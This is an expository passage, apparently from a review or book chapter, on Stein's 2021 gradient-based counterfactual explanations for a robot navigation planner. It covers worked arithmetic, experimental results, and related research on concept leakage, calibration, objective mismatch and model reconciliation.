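A decision between twelve subgoals depends on 36 estimates, but someone who asks "Why the classroom and not the hallway?" needs only a few of them. Stein's 2021 paper gives an algorithm that finds those few and works out how they would have to differ for the robot to choose the hallway. The algorithm changes the robot's neural network in small steps until the robot would choose the hallway, then reports what changed.

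### From the question to the numbers

The planner's neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights and written θ, that determine its estimates of P_S, R_S and R_E. Stein writes σ for the full list of these estimates. Changing the weights changes σ, which changes the expected cost of every plan.

The person's question names an action a_h that the robot did not take, and the robot chose a_c. The algorithm compares their expected costs:

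$$\Delta Q = Q(a_h) - Q(a_c)$$

The robot keeps its own choice as long as ΔQ is positive. In the classroom example, let p be the chance that the classroom leads to the goal and h the chance that the hallway does. With the distances used earlier, the robot travels an average of 130 − 45p metres if it tries the classroom first and 165 − 55h metres if it tries the hallway first. So ΔQ is 35 + 45p − 55h, which comes to 34.25 metres when p is 90% and h is 75%.

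The algorithm uses gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, to bring ΔQ down to zero. Gradient descent calculates how fast ΔQ would change with each weight, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers ΔQ fastest. This requires ΔQ to change smoothly with the weights, which it does if the order in which the robot would try the remaining regions stays fixed.

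The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run the network with its original weights and record the estimates.
2. Compute ΔQ from them.
3. Score each estimate by its influence on ΔQ and keep the most important ones, typically four.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers ΔQ, counting only the influence of those four.
5. Run the network again, recompute ΔQ, and go back to step 4 if it is still above zero.
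6. Subtract the original estimates from the new ones. The differences are the content of the explanation.

The importance score in step 3 is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial \Delta Q}{\partial \sigma_i}\,\nabla_\theta \sigma_i \cdot \frac{\nabla_\theta \Delta Q}{\lVert \nabla_\theta \Delta Q \rVert}$$

The first factor is how strongly ΔQ depends on estimate i, and the second is how that estimate depends on the weights. The fraction at the end is the direction in which ΔQ rises fastest. Together they give the estimate's contribution to the change in ΔQ over one small step of gradient descent. Step 4 then updates the weights by

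$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top four}} \frac{\partial \Delta Q}{\partial \sigma_i}\,\nabla_\theta \sigma_i$$

where η sets the size of the step. Stein calls this a masked update because it multiplies the contributions of all the other estimates by zero.

A toy version of the network illustrates the procedure. Each of its two probabilities has a single weight of its own, and its costs are fixed. Like Stein's network, it turns a raw score into a probability with the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 1, so the same change in weight moves a probability of 90% less than one of 75%. ΔQ changes at a rate of 45 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 4.05 metres per unit of the classroom's weight and 55 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 10.3 metres per unit of the hallway's. The importance scores are 1.5 for the classroom and 9.6 for the hallway.

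Gradient descent therefore mostly raises the hallway's chance at first. As that chance approaches 100%, its curve flattens and the classroom's chance falls faster. ΔQ reaches zero when the classroom is at about 38% and the hallway at about 95%.

If the algorithm were limited to one estimate instead of four, it would select the probability that the hallway leads to the goal, and it would fail to reverse the decision. Raising that probability to 1 would still leave ΔQ at 20.5 metres. The importance score measures the effect of the first small change, so the estimate with the highest score may not be able to reverse the decision on its own.

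### The sentence

Simple templates turn the differences into English. The subgoal with the most important estimate comes first, and the program fills in the old and new values.

In Stein's maze example, a green path marks the only route to the goal. The robot headed for Subgoal 0, although the path led to Subgoal 1. According to the generated explanation, it would have preferred Subgoal 1 if it had believed that Subgoal 0 was "significantly less likely to lead to the goal (36%, down from 98%)". The explanation lists three other changes: Subgoal 1's chance of leading to the goal rises from 86% to 94%, the distance to the goal through Subgoal 0 rises from 5.7 to 6.0 metres, and the distance through Subgoal 1 falls from 6.0 to 5.8 metres.

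The first change exposes the robot's mistake in giving a 98% chance to a route that does not exist. The true chance was zero, and the algorithm stopped at 36% only because the preference had reversed by then. A reader who takes 36% as the right value would still be badly wrong about Subgoal 0.

The two cost changes are 20 or 30 centimetres and add almost nothing. They take up as much of the sentence as the drop from 98% to 36%, and only the words "slightly" and "significantly" mark the difference. Stein suggests that an explanation without exact numbers might be easier to read. His explanations also include a map of how the plan would change.

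A person can also ask about a decision that seems right. Suppose the robot gives the classroom a 10% chance, follows the hallway, and explains that it would have entered the classroom if that chance had been above about 14%. This confirms that the robot rated the classroom a probable dead end. It also shows how close the decision was, which "I followed the hallway because classrooms are usually dead ends" would not.

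### Several answers, or none

The robot at the classroom door has many possible counterfactual explanations. The table changes one estimate at a time and leaves the others at their original values.

| Estimate | Original value | Robot takes the hallway if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Classroom's chance of leading to the goal | 90% | below about 14% |
| Hallway's chance of leading to the goal | 75% | (no value is enough) |
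| Distance to the goal through the classroom | 80 m | above about 133 m |
| Distance wasted if the classroom is a dead end | 10 m | above about 353 m |
| Distance wasted if the hallway is a dead end | 60 m | (no value is enough) |

Changing both chances together gives more answers. If the hallway's chance is 95%, the choice flips once the classroom's chance falls below about 38%. If the hallway is certain to lead to the goal, a 44% chance for the classroom is low enough. To illustrate the kind of answer he wants in this situation, Stein lowers the classroom's chance to 10% and raises the hallway's to 95%. With the distances used here, lowering the classroom's chance to 10% would be enough by itself.

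Some questions don't have the kind of answer the person wants. If an engineer asks how promising the hallway would have to look for the robot to try it first while the classroom stays at 90%, the arithmetic gives a chance of 137%, which is impossible. And if the robot gave the hallway less than about a 64% chance, it would try the classroom first even if it were sure the classroom was a dead end, because the classroom is so quick to check.

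Researchers call the existence of several valid counterfactuals the Rashomon effect. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) notes that it is often unclear which of them, or how many, a user should see. The problem also affects robots that use no subgoals. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025) describes ten counterfactuals for a single decision by a small wheeled robot with a clear path to its goal. The researchers asked what would have made the robot reverse, and the counterfactuals placed an obstacle in front of it. In another situation, one counterfactual added obstacles in front of the robot to make it drive forward, which the researchers found illogical.

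That team could test its counterfactuals by putting a cardboard box on the floor. Stein's counterfactuals change what the robot believes about space it hasn't seen, so they can only be tested inside the planner.

In a 2021 post about the work, Stein describes the result of gradient descent as the smallest possible change that reverses the behaviour. The algorithm doesn't guarantee this. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out the standard method for finding a small change, which includes an explicit penalty for distance:

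$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here x is the original input, x′ the changed one, f the program's output, and y′ the output the person asked about. The first term pushes the output towards y′, and d keeps x′ close to x. Wachter and colleagues also start the search from several random points, because gradient descent can stop at an answer that no small step improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere.

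Stein's algorithm has no d and starts from one point. Small steps and an early stop should keep the changes modest, but "smallest" can be measured in more than one way. If we count changed estimates, the best answer using the two probabilities is to lower the classroom's chance to 14%. If we count total percentage points, it is better to lower the classroom's chance to 44% and raise the hallway's to 100%, which takes 71 points instead of 76. Gradient descent on the toy network ended at 38% and 95%, which isn't the smallest change by either measure.

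One response is to give every closest change. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates this with a program that takes three yes-or-no inputs and returns yes if the first two are both yes or if the third is. When only the first input is yes, the program returns no. Changing either the second or the third input would reverse that result, so the complete explanation is "the second or the third", and giving only one of them is true but incomplete. Ignatiev and colleagues warn that the complete list can be exponentially long or even infinite. For the robot it would be infinite, since the two probabilities can take any value along a line.

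Their practical alternative is an explanation that states which inputs change and which stay fixed, so that the new outcome is certain whatever happens to the rest. A similar statement for the robot might be: "I would have taken the hallway if the classroom's chance were 10%, provided the hallway's chance was at least 72% and the distances were the same." This is longer than Stein's sentence, but it includes the conditions under which the counterfactual holds.

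### Changes that the sentence leaves out

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that some variables had different values while all the others stayed constant. Stein's explanations don't quite fit this definition because all the estimates come from the same weights. The mask limits which estimates guide the update, but when the algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the classroom's chance, the estimates for the hallway and every other frontier change too.

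This can make the sentence misleading. Suppose the explanation given is only that the classroom's chance would have to fall to 35%, but the same adjustment also raises the hallway's chance from 75% to 95%. With the adjusted weights, the robot would take the hallway. But someone checking the sentence would use 35% for the classroom and the original 75% for the hallway, and would get 114.25 metres for the classroom plan and 123.75 metres for the hallway plan. They would conclude that the robot should still enter the classroom.

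Stein acknowledges that the other estimates change, but argues that the explanation is still accurate because adjusting the weights until the reported estimates reach their new values would produce the new behaviour. This is true of the weights, but a reader sees only the reported estimates and will probably assume that the others stayed the same. The program could guard against this by putting the four reported values into the planner's equation, keeping everything else at its original value, and checking that the choice still reverses. If it doesn't, the program could report a fifth estimate or continue the search.

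### Training by explaining

Stein wants explanations to be accurate and useful. He considers them accurate by construction, since they come from the same network and equation used to make the decision. Usefulness is harder to measure. Researchers often judge subjectively whether a few explanations seem sensible. Stein instead tests whether the explanations contain enough information to correct a robot that behaves badly.

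He tests this by training the robot with the procedure that generates the explanations. The training data come from a simulated robot that makes 1,000 journeys in each type of environment using the optimistic planner, which treats unseen space as empty. At every step, the program saves the map, the robot's position and the camera images. It also saves the choice of an oracle, a program that knows the whole map and picks the subgoal on the shortest route to the goal.

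During training, the oracle's subgoal takes the place of the one a person would ask about, as if the question were why the robot did not choose it. For each saved decision, the program computes ΔQ between the oracle's subgoal and the best alternative according to the network, finds the most important estimates and takes one masked step to lower ΔQ. If the network already ranks the oracle's subgoal first, the step increases its margin over the second-best option. To generate an explanation, the algorithm instead repeats the step on a single decision until the choice flips.

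There are some differences between the two procedures. In training, Stein replaces ΔQ with

$$L = \sqrt{1 + \ln\!\big(1 + e^{\Delta Q}\big)}$$

so that the network learns most from close decisions. If ΔQ is in metres, the slope of L is 0.24 when the oracle's choice looks one metre worse than the alternative. It is only 0.08 when the difference is 34.25 metres, as in the classroom example, and 0.003 when the robot already prefers the oracle's choice by five metres. Lowering L changes the weights in the same direction as lowering ΔQ, so this replacement affects how much the network learns from each decision but not what it learns.

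Stein also adds two penalties that are not used when the robot generates an explanation. The first, the supervised loss, penalises wrong values of P_S, using labels that record whether each subgoal really leads to the goal. It helps when the network's output is so close to 0 or 1 that the logistic curve is nearly flat and leaves almost no gradient. The second penalises negative distances and expected costs outside rough limits.

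### A thousand journeys in each environment

Stein tested four planners, each on 1,000 journeys in new mazes and 1,000 in new university buildings, with the same starting points and goals for all four. Two had learned by explaining, one with all the estimates and one with only the four most important at each step. The learned baseline used the same network but was trained only on the two extra penalties, with no comparison to the oracle's choices. The non-learned baseline was the optimistic planner. The table shows the average distance travelled.

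| Planner | Maze | University buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by explaining, four estimates | 14.94 | 42.46 |
| Trained by explaining, all estimates | 14.94 | 43.52 |
| Learned baseline | 19.17 | 44.34 |
| Non-learned baseline | 19.45 | 46.70 |

In the maze, the planners trained by explaining travelled 23.2% less than the optimistic planner, while the learned baseline barely improved on it. Stein notes that the supervised loss alone gives good performance in the maze if its weight is high. He cut that weight by a factor of 40 for all three learned planners to make the effect of the explanations visible, and the baseline had little else to learn from. The result therefore shows that the explanation step can make up for missing labels, but not that it works better than labels.

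The university buildings are a fairer test, because Stein didn't make that cut there. The planner trained with four estimates travelled 9.1% less than the optimistic one and 4.2% less than the learned baseline. Using all the estimates reduced its advantage over the learned baseline to 1.8%. Stein suggests that the limit of four may act as a regulariser, which keeps the network from fitting chance patterns in the training data.

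Differences of this size are hard to interpret because Stein trained each planner only once, with a single random seed. The seed sets the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights, so another seed might have produced a somewhat better or worse planner. A thousand journeys give a good measure of how well one trained network performs, but not of how much the result would vary if he trained it again. The advantage of four estimates over all of them (1.06) is larger than that of all of them over the baseline (0.82), and either could be partly luck.

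The baseline was also at a disadvantage in both environments because its labels did not include route lengths. Its estimates of R_S and R_E only had to stay within the rough limits, whereas the other two planners could improve theirs through the comparison with the oracle. Part of their advantage may come simply from having distance information to learn from. A network trained on recorded route lengths, as in the procedure that Arnob and Stein later described, would have been a stronger baseline.

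### Correcting fifty bad journeys

Training combines the effects of many explanation steps. To test whether a single explanation can help, Stein selected the 50 university journeys on which the planner trained with four estimates did worst compared with the optimistic planner. He intervened once on each journey, at the start of the longest stretch in which the robot disagreed with the oracle. The algorithm generated an explanation of why the robot had not made the oracle's choice, and the robot kept the resulting weights until it reached the goal.

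| Planner on the 50 selected journeys | Average distance | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, no intervention | 124.24 | |
| Learned, explanation with four estimates | 93.77 | 37 of 50 |
| Learned, explanation with all estimates | 92.81 | 43 of 50 |
| Optimistic | 85.05 | |

In one of these journeys, the robot turned back from a hallway to search a series of classrooms and offices. After the intervention, it continued down the hallway and did well for the rest of the journey. The intervention could easily have caused new mistakes, because the changed weights affect every later decision.

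The intervention shortened the average journey by about a quarter, but the robot still travelled roughly 10% farther than the optimistic planner, so using one explanation often removed only part of the extra distance. This doesn't mean that the corrected robot is worse in general, because Stein had picked journeys that suited the optimistic planner unusually well.

Some explanations failed. The gradient could vanish before the choice flipped, or the algorithm could propose impossible values, such as a negative expected cost. Keeping only four estimates made vanishing gradients more likely, since the most important estimates can change as the weights change, much as in the toy network, where the hallway's chance mattered most at first but could not flip the decision alone. Stein considers these failures a serious obstacle to wider use. Extra penalties might prevent them but could also bias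 the explanations.

Over all 1,000 university journeys, the interventions with four estimates saved 3.6% of the distance the robot would otherwise have travelled. The paper's abstract gives a total improvement of 12.7% over the optimistic planner, apparently by adding this 3.6% to the earlier 9.1%. But the two percentages are measured against different baselines, and the total improvement over the optimistic planner is about 12.3%.

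The experiment leaves open how much of the benefit came from the explanation. The main results don't include a robot that obeyed the oracle once at the same point and kept its old weights. If that robot had also averaged about 93, changing the weights would have added nothing beyond the order to go the other way. Correcting the robot was also easier in the experiment than it would be for a person watching it, because the oracle knew the right subgoal and Stein could look at the whole journey to find where the worst stretch began. An engineer who sees a robot enter a classroom can't be sure that the hallway is better, or that this is the decision worth correcting.

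### Information and understanding

No people took part in these tests. The oracle supplied the questions, and the answers went to a neural network. The results are good evidence that the differences the algorithm computes contain information about what was wrong with a decision. If the changes to the estimates had been irrelevant, a robot trained on them would not have learned to travel shorter distances, and changing its beliefs once would not have kept it out of the classrooms.

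However, the network did not learn from the sentence. At each step it received an exact adjustment for every weight and had the camera images to connect that adjustment with, whereas a person gets four old values and four new ones. The names of the estimates also make no difference to the network, so replacing "likely to lead to the goal" with "quantity 7" would leave every distance in the two tables unchanged but make the explanation useless to a person. The test therefore can't detect whether the words make sense, or whether the estimates still mean what the words suggest.

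In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) compared people with programs trained to answer the same questions using the same explanations. In one task, both had to predict whether a model's output would go up if a certain input increased. The explanations came from LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a simple model around a single decision. After 1,000 training examples, the program answered 99.7% of the questions correctly, while the 20 people who saw LIME explanations averaged 69.4%.

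The same study gives a reason to take tests like Stein's seriously, because LIME was the best explanation method in that task for both the program and the people. With the other methods, people did no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using such programs to choose which explanations to test on people. They warn against treating a program's accuracy as a measure of how much an explanation helps people, and say that small differences between explanations may not carry over from programs to people.

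Some direct evidence also suggests that counterfactual sentences can be hard to use. In *Fostering human-robot mutual understanding by explaining the internal beliefs*, Love reports an experiment with a robot that decides which person in a group to approach. An explanation could give a reason, for example that the robot tried to talk to person A because person C showed little interest in it. It could also add the counterfactual that the robot would have tried to talk to person C if person C had been very interested. Participants who received only reasons got better at predicting the robot's decisions than people who received no explanation, but those who also received counterfactuals did not. Love suspects that the longer explanations were too much to take in.

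The tasks differ, since Love's participants predicted future behaviour while Stein's reader looks for a faulty estimate. But Stein's sentences consist entirely of counterfactuals, up to four in a row, and the reader has to work out the reason. A direct statement of the reason, such as "I thought the classroom was 90% likely to lead to the goal", might be enough for someone who knows the building.

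In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues show how to connect a simulated test to a human one. Fifty people who could see complete maps wrote 1,200 messages to help a partner find a hidden treasure. A language model turned each message into guidance for a simulated navigator that could see only its immediate surroundings. Each message's score depended on whether the navigator reached the treasure, how far it travelled and how often it needed new guidance.

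Zhou and colleagues then tested these scores with people, using preregistered predictions. Fifty people rated the higher-scoring messages as more helpful. Another 150 searched for the treasure with one message per map, and their paths averaged about 8 steps shorter than those of people without messages. Improving a message from bad to medium, or from medium to good, shortened paths by roughly another 4 steps, although the benefit varied between maps.

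These messages were directions to a known place, which can work even if the listener never learns why the route is right. An explanation of a robot's mistake has a different purpose. To test Stein's sentences in the same way, researchers could show people a robot's map and explanation, ask them which estimate is wrong, and see whether they can predict what the robot will do at the next door.

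## When a number no longer means what its name says

To find the faulty estimate in a robot's explanation, a person has to assume that each estimate measures what its name describes. If the robot puts the chance that a hallway leads to the goal at 94%, most people will expect about 94 of 100 such hallways to lead there. Stein warns that this may be wrong, because good planning may require the robot to "cheat" by estimating artificially high chances so that it doesn't miss possible routes to the goal. He did not measure how far his planner's estimates were from the truth.

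### A false estimate and a right decision

A false estimate can improve a decision when another part of the calculation is wrong. Suppose the robot must again choose between the classroom and the hallway, with the same distances as before and the same assumption that the last remaining region leads to the goal. Classrooms like this one lead to the goal 20% of the time, and hallways like this one do so 60% of the time. The planner sets R_E for the hallway at 60 metres because it assumes that the robot explores the whole region before turning back. In reality, the robot would notice after ten metres that the hallway bends away from the goal, so a dead end would add only 20 metres of travel.

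The classroom plan averages 121 metres. With an R_E of 60 metres, the hallway plan comes to 132 metres, so the robot enters the classroom. With the distance a dead end really adds, the hallway plan comes to 116 metres, so the robot should have taken the hallway. Changing any one of the three hallway estimates can correct the choice.

| Hallway estimates | P_S | R_S | R_E | Expected distance, hallway first |
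|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the planner defines them | 60% | 100 m | 60 m | 132 m |
| With a higher chance of success | 89% | 100 m | 60 m | 116 m |
| With a shorter route to the goal | 60% | 73 m | 60 m | 116 m |
| With a cheaper dead end | 60% | 100 m | 20 m | 116 m |

The last three rows give the same choice and the same expected distance, but only the last row describes what would happen in the building. Any chance above 80% would also give the right choice, so the network could report 94%. The robot would then take the right hallway, but its reported chance of having to turn back would be 6% instead of 40%.

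Stein's training procedure allows such errors. Its main term depends only on the difference between the expected costs of two plans, so it can't distinguish the last three rows. The labels for P_S pull that estimate back towards 60%, but the two distances have only rough limits, so they can probably drift further.

The main term reflects how often the oracle, which knows the map, prefers a choice, regardless of how many metres that choice saves. In the original example, the classroom has a 90% chance of leading to the goal, and its plan is 34.25 metres shorter on average. The oracle picks the classroom nine times out of ten. If the network can't tell those nine cases from the tenth, and distances are in metres, the main term is smallest on average when the estimated difference is about 2.9 metres. To shrink the difference from 34.25 metres to 2.9, the network has to make at least one estimate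 false. Here the change makes the classroom look worse than it is, so inflated chances are only one possible distortion.

### Regions that overlap

Loops in a building can also change what the estimates mean. Suppose a back door connects the classroom to the far end of the hallway, and the goal lies beyond that point if there is a way through. Each region then has, say, a 75% chance of leading to the goal, but the two always succeed or fail together. The planner treats them as independent, so it puts the chance that both fail at 25% of 25%, or about 6%, when the real chance is 25%. Each estimate is correct, but two separate probabilities can't show that the outcomes are linked.

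The planner also permanently rules out a region when it works out what would follow a failure there. The region may still connect to the goal if the robot has seen only part of it or if there is another way in. A network trained on the oracle's choices could compensate for the lost route by raising the probability it assigns to the region that contains it, which is the kind of cheating Stein describes.

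Even an accurate label can mislead. If a classroom's only other exit opens onto the hallway, the classroom still leads to the goal in the sense that a route through it exists. But a person told that it is "90% likely to lead to the goal" will probably imagine a shortcut, not a detour back to the hallway.

### Named concepts that carry other information

Researchers have measured a similar problem in concept bottleneck models. These models first score named concepts, such as "black wings", and then use only those scores to choose a label, such as a species of bird. Researchers use the term "leakage" for information in the scores that doesn't belong to the concepts.

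Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to score whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using only pictures of other digits. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The true answer to both questions was always "no", so if the scores had conveyed only that, the second network would have been right half the time. It was right 69% of the time because the scores also varied with how much each picture looked like a 4 or a 5, which gave some information about which digit it was.

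Earlier researchers had blamed leakage on training both stages together, but Mahinpei and colleagues found it here even though they had trained the concept scores first, without reference to odd and even. They also found that replacing the scores with yes-or-no answers may not prevent leakage completely, because many answers together can still describe the picture.

A concept bottleneck model is only partly comparable to Stein's planner. Its second stage is usually learned, so it can find a pattern hidden in the decimals of a score. The planner's second stage is a fixed equation that treats P_S as a probability, so a hidden pattern would only distort the calculation. The closer parallel is a concept score that shifts to compensate for something the second stage can't express.

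Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. They gave models a final stage that could only add up weighted concepts, and compared tasks that fit this form with tasks that needed a more complicated rule. Leakage was higher with the more complicated rule in seven of nine comparisons, and stronger training on the concept labels generally did not remove the difference. Leaving out relevant concepts raised leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. The planner's equation has both weaknesses, since it is too simple for buildings with loops and has no term for turning back early.

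To measure the leakage in a single concept, Parisini and colleagues compute

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\max\{I(s, y) - I(t, y),\ 0\}}{H(y)}$$

where s is the model's score for the concept, t is the concept's true value and y is the final label. I is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. The result is zero if the model's score reveals no more about the label than the true concept does.

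Ordinary accuracy can fail to reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models with final accuracies of 99.0% and 99.1%, both of which also got over 99% of the concepts right. When they replaced every concept score with its true value, one model did as well as its final stage could, while the other fell 30 percentage points short. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, a 2025 paper, also notes that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly harm performance.

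Training can reduce leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) adds a training penalty that cut the leakage score by 73%, from 0.279 to 0.075, in a test on news articles with pictures. Accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 98.0%. But a low score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs with scores from 0.0017 to 0.1084. The design with the lowest score has almost no leakage because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the label from the image.

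### When a correct correction makes things worse

Some researchers think leakage can be useful. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model often needs extra information to be accurate. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still improves when a person corrects its concepts. To encourage this, he trains models to perform well when every concept is set to its true value.

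People rarely correct every concept, though. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) tested partial correction on bird images, using models with 50 named concepts and correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Even with the training method of Espinosa Zarlenga, who co-wrote the paper, predictions in 91.2% of the orders were at some point worse than before any correction. An additional penalty on harmful corrections reduced this to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

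The hallway example shows how the same thing could happen to a robot. An engineer finds that only 60% of such hallways lead to the goal and corrects the robot's figure of 89%. R_E is still 60 metres, so the estimated distance for the hallway plan rises to 132 metres, and the robot makes the worse choice of entering the classroom.

### Accurate models and useful models

The same tension exists in robots and game-playing programs that learn to predict the results of their actions. Engineers usually train the model to predict accurately, then use it to earn rewards. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the gap between these two aims in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They searched for small changes to a model, used by a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, that would lower the reward without making the predictions less accurate. By altering only the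 model's last layer, they reduced the reward from 176 to 98, while the model's accuracy score improved slightly.

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys and classifies the remedies proposed up to that point. The problem persists in newer models. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of one model and finds that the version with the best short-term predictions was the worst for planning over long distances. With only three versions, the cause is hard to identify.

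Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, ran a more controlled test. In a small grid world, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Half of the quantities it predicted mattered for this task, such as the position of the key, and half did not, such as the position of a wandering object. Wang and colleagues added noise to one half or the other. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% succeeded in 97% and 37% of attempts. Across 55 models, success had a correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error in the relevant quantities.

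The reverse also matters for an explanation, because good behaviour can hide a bad estimate. In the original example, the robot enters the classroom whenever it gives the classroom more than about a 14% chance. Estimates of 20% and 99% lead to the same journey, but a person would interpret them very differently.

Engineers sometimes want a model to overestimate rewards. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) adjusts a predictive model while it is in use, favouring high predicted rewards as well as a good fit to what the agent has observed. The idea goes back to a method Kumar and Becker proposed in 1982. This bias may produce better plans, but a robot that used it could not present its predictions as neutral forecasts.

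### Checking forecasts against outcomes

Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted events happen. Among frontiers with a P_S of about 90%, roughly 90% should lead to the goal. If P_S is calibrated, the number that do would usually fall between 84 and 96 out of 100, so a count of 60 would show that P_S was too high. Researchers can check R_S and R_E by comparing the average predicted distance with the average recorded distance.

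This test is easy in simulation, where a complete map shows what lies beyond every frontier. A real robot only learns what is in the regions it explores, and it tends to explore those it rates highly. If it wrongly gives classrooms a 5% chance, it may rarely enter one and so collect little evidence of the mistake. Even a perfectly calibrated network may not help the robot choose between frontiers. If 40% of all frontiers lead to the goal, a network would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every frontier a 40% chance.

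Probabilities from a language model need the same check, and a short journey can't replace it. In their 2026 object-search experiments, Paudel and colleagues judged such probabilities by how far the robot travelled. But in the earlier example, the mug may be on a shelf 12 metres away or on a table 2 metres away, with 10 metres between them. Trying the table first is never worse on average, whatever the two probabilities are, so the robot would still take the best route even if the language model's numbers were wildly wrong.

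### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to train each estimate on labels of the quantity it is named after, but this may make the robot behave worse. In Stein's university buildings, the planner trained without the main term did worse than those trained with it, though it also lacked distance labels, which may explain part of the gap.

Moreau and colleagues found a large loss of accuracy on bird images. An unrestricted network identified 91.3% of the birds. Their own model, trained as a whole with the leakage penalty, identified 79.3%, and a model whose concept scores came from separate training identified 66.2%.

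Labels also can't repair the equation. In the hallway example, estimates that fit the planner's definitions wrongly send the robot into the classroom. It would work better to redefine R_E as the distance the robot really travels before it turns back. R_E would then be 20 metres, and the robot would make the right choice with true numbers. To produce labels for this definition, researchers would have to simulate the robot's behaviour at every frontier, and again whenever that behaviour changed.

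Engineers could instead use two networks, one to supply the numbers for planning and another to give people calibrated forecasts. The forecasts would then no longer be the reason for the decision. A person who heard "60%" and did the arithmetic would conclude that the robot should have entered the classroom. The planner would lose the main advantage of being interpretable by design.

Another option is to put the distortion in a separate term, such as an explicit bonus for regions that the equation undervalues. The robot could then report that it gave the hallway a 60% chance and took 16 metres off the expected distance. But training may not keep the bonus separate from the probability. Mahinpei and colleagues gave a model an extra, unnamed value to hold the information missing from its named concepts. The extra value did not reliably pick up the missing concept, and the named scores still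 carried information beyond the concepts they were named for.

The robot could also report only how its options rank by likelihood, for example that it considered the hallway more likely than the classroom to lead to the goal. This stays true if the hallway's estimate is moderately inflated, say from 60% to 89%. However, a ranking doesn't show how close the decision was or explain why a robot would look into an unlikely classroom simply because it was nearby.

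### From the picture to the number

If the network's estimates are perfectly calibrated, 90% of the classrooms it rates at 90% lead to the goal. A person still can't tell from the explanation what about a particular classroom led to its rating, because the step from image to estimate remains opaque.

The network could also be right because of a pattern that doesn't hold in every building. Suppose classrooms with glass doors usually had a second exit in the training buildings. A network that relied on the glass would pass a calibration test in similar buildings. On a new campus where every classroom has a glass door, it would rate them all at 90%, and the robot's explanation would not show that the door was the reason.

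*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a concept score misrepresents its concept, even without leakage, because its training data differ from the task's data. Stein trained his network on simulated images, so using it in a real building would create the same kind of mismatch.

He suggests applying existing tools for inspecting image networks, or building the network to be interpretable from the start. For instance, engineers could have it score visible cues such as "second door" or "glass door" and compute P_S from those scores. A person could then see that the glass had raised the estimate. But this would make the network a concept bottleneck model, and the score for "second door" might itself carry information about something else in the picture.

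## Explanation methods for planners that have an explicit model

Engineers write the models of many planners by hand, so unlike the weights of a neural network, each part already has a meaning that an explanation can use. Researchers have tested several of these explanations on people.

### Correcting a person's picture of the task

A symbolic task planner uses operators such as OpenDoor, which list an action's preconditions and effects, to search for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that achieves the goal. Such planners usually meet Stein's first criterion because engineers name the actions, and his second because the operators list each action's effects.

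A person may still find a plan strange if their model of the task differs from the robot's. Model reconciliation explains the plan by correcting the person's model. It needs the robot's plan, the robot's model and an estimate of what the person believes that model to be. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes the method in detail.

One example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, because otherwise it may topple over.

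| | Robot's model | Person's model |
|---|---|---|
| Before moving, the robot must | tuck its arm and lower its torso | do nothing special |
| Tucking the arm | also lowers the torso | only tucks the arm |
| Crouching | lowers the torso | lowers the torso |

To carry a block to another place, the robot picks it up, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. The person sees no reason for the robot to tuck its arm. The explanation corrects one thing in the person's understanding of the robot: it can't move unless its arm is tucked. Once the person knows this, they can't think of a shorter plan either.

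In general, let π be the robot's plan, M the person's model and E a set of corrections, all of them true in the robot's model. E explains the plan if

$$C(\pi,\, M+E) = C^*(M+E)$$

The left side is the cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model, and the right side is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. A program finds the smallest E by starting from the person's model, changing one item at a time to match the robot's, and stopping when the two sides are equal.

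The smallest explanation can stop working when the person learns more about the robot's model. If they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will look wrong again, because they don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso and will expect the robot to crouch as well. A longer explanation that includes both facts about the torso still works whatever else the person learns about the model.

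Model reconciliation answers a contrastive question without knowing which alternative the person has in mind, because the robot's plan is at least as good as any other under the corrected model. If the person names an alternative, the explanation can be shorter because it only has to address that one. Another method makes the planner include the action the person expected and shows that the resulting plan is worse. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that one such example doesn't prove that every plan with that action is worse.

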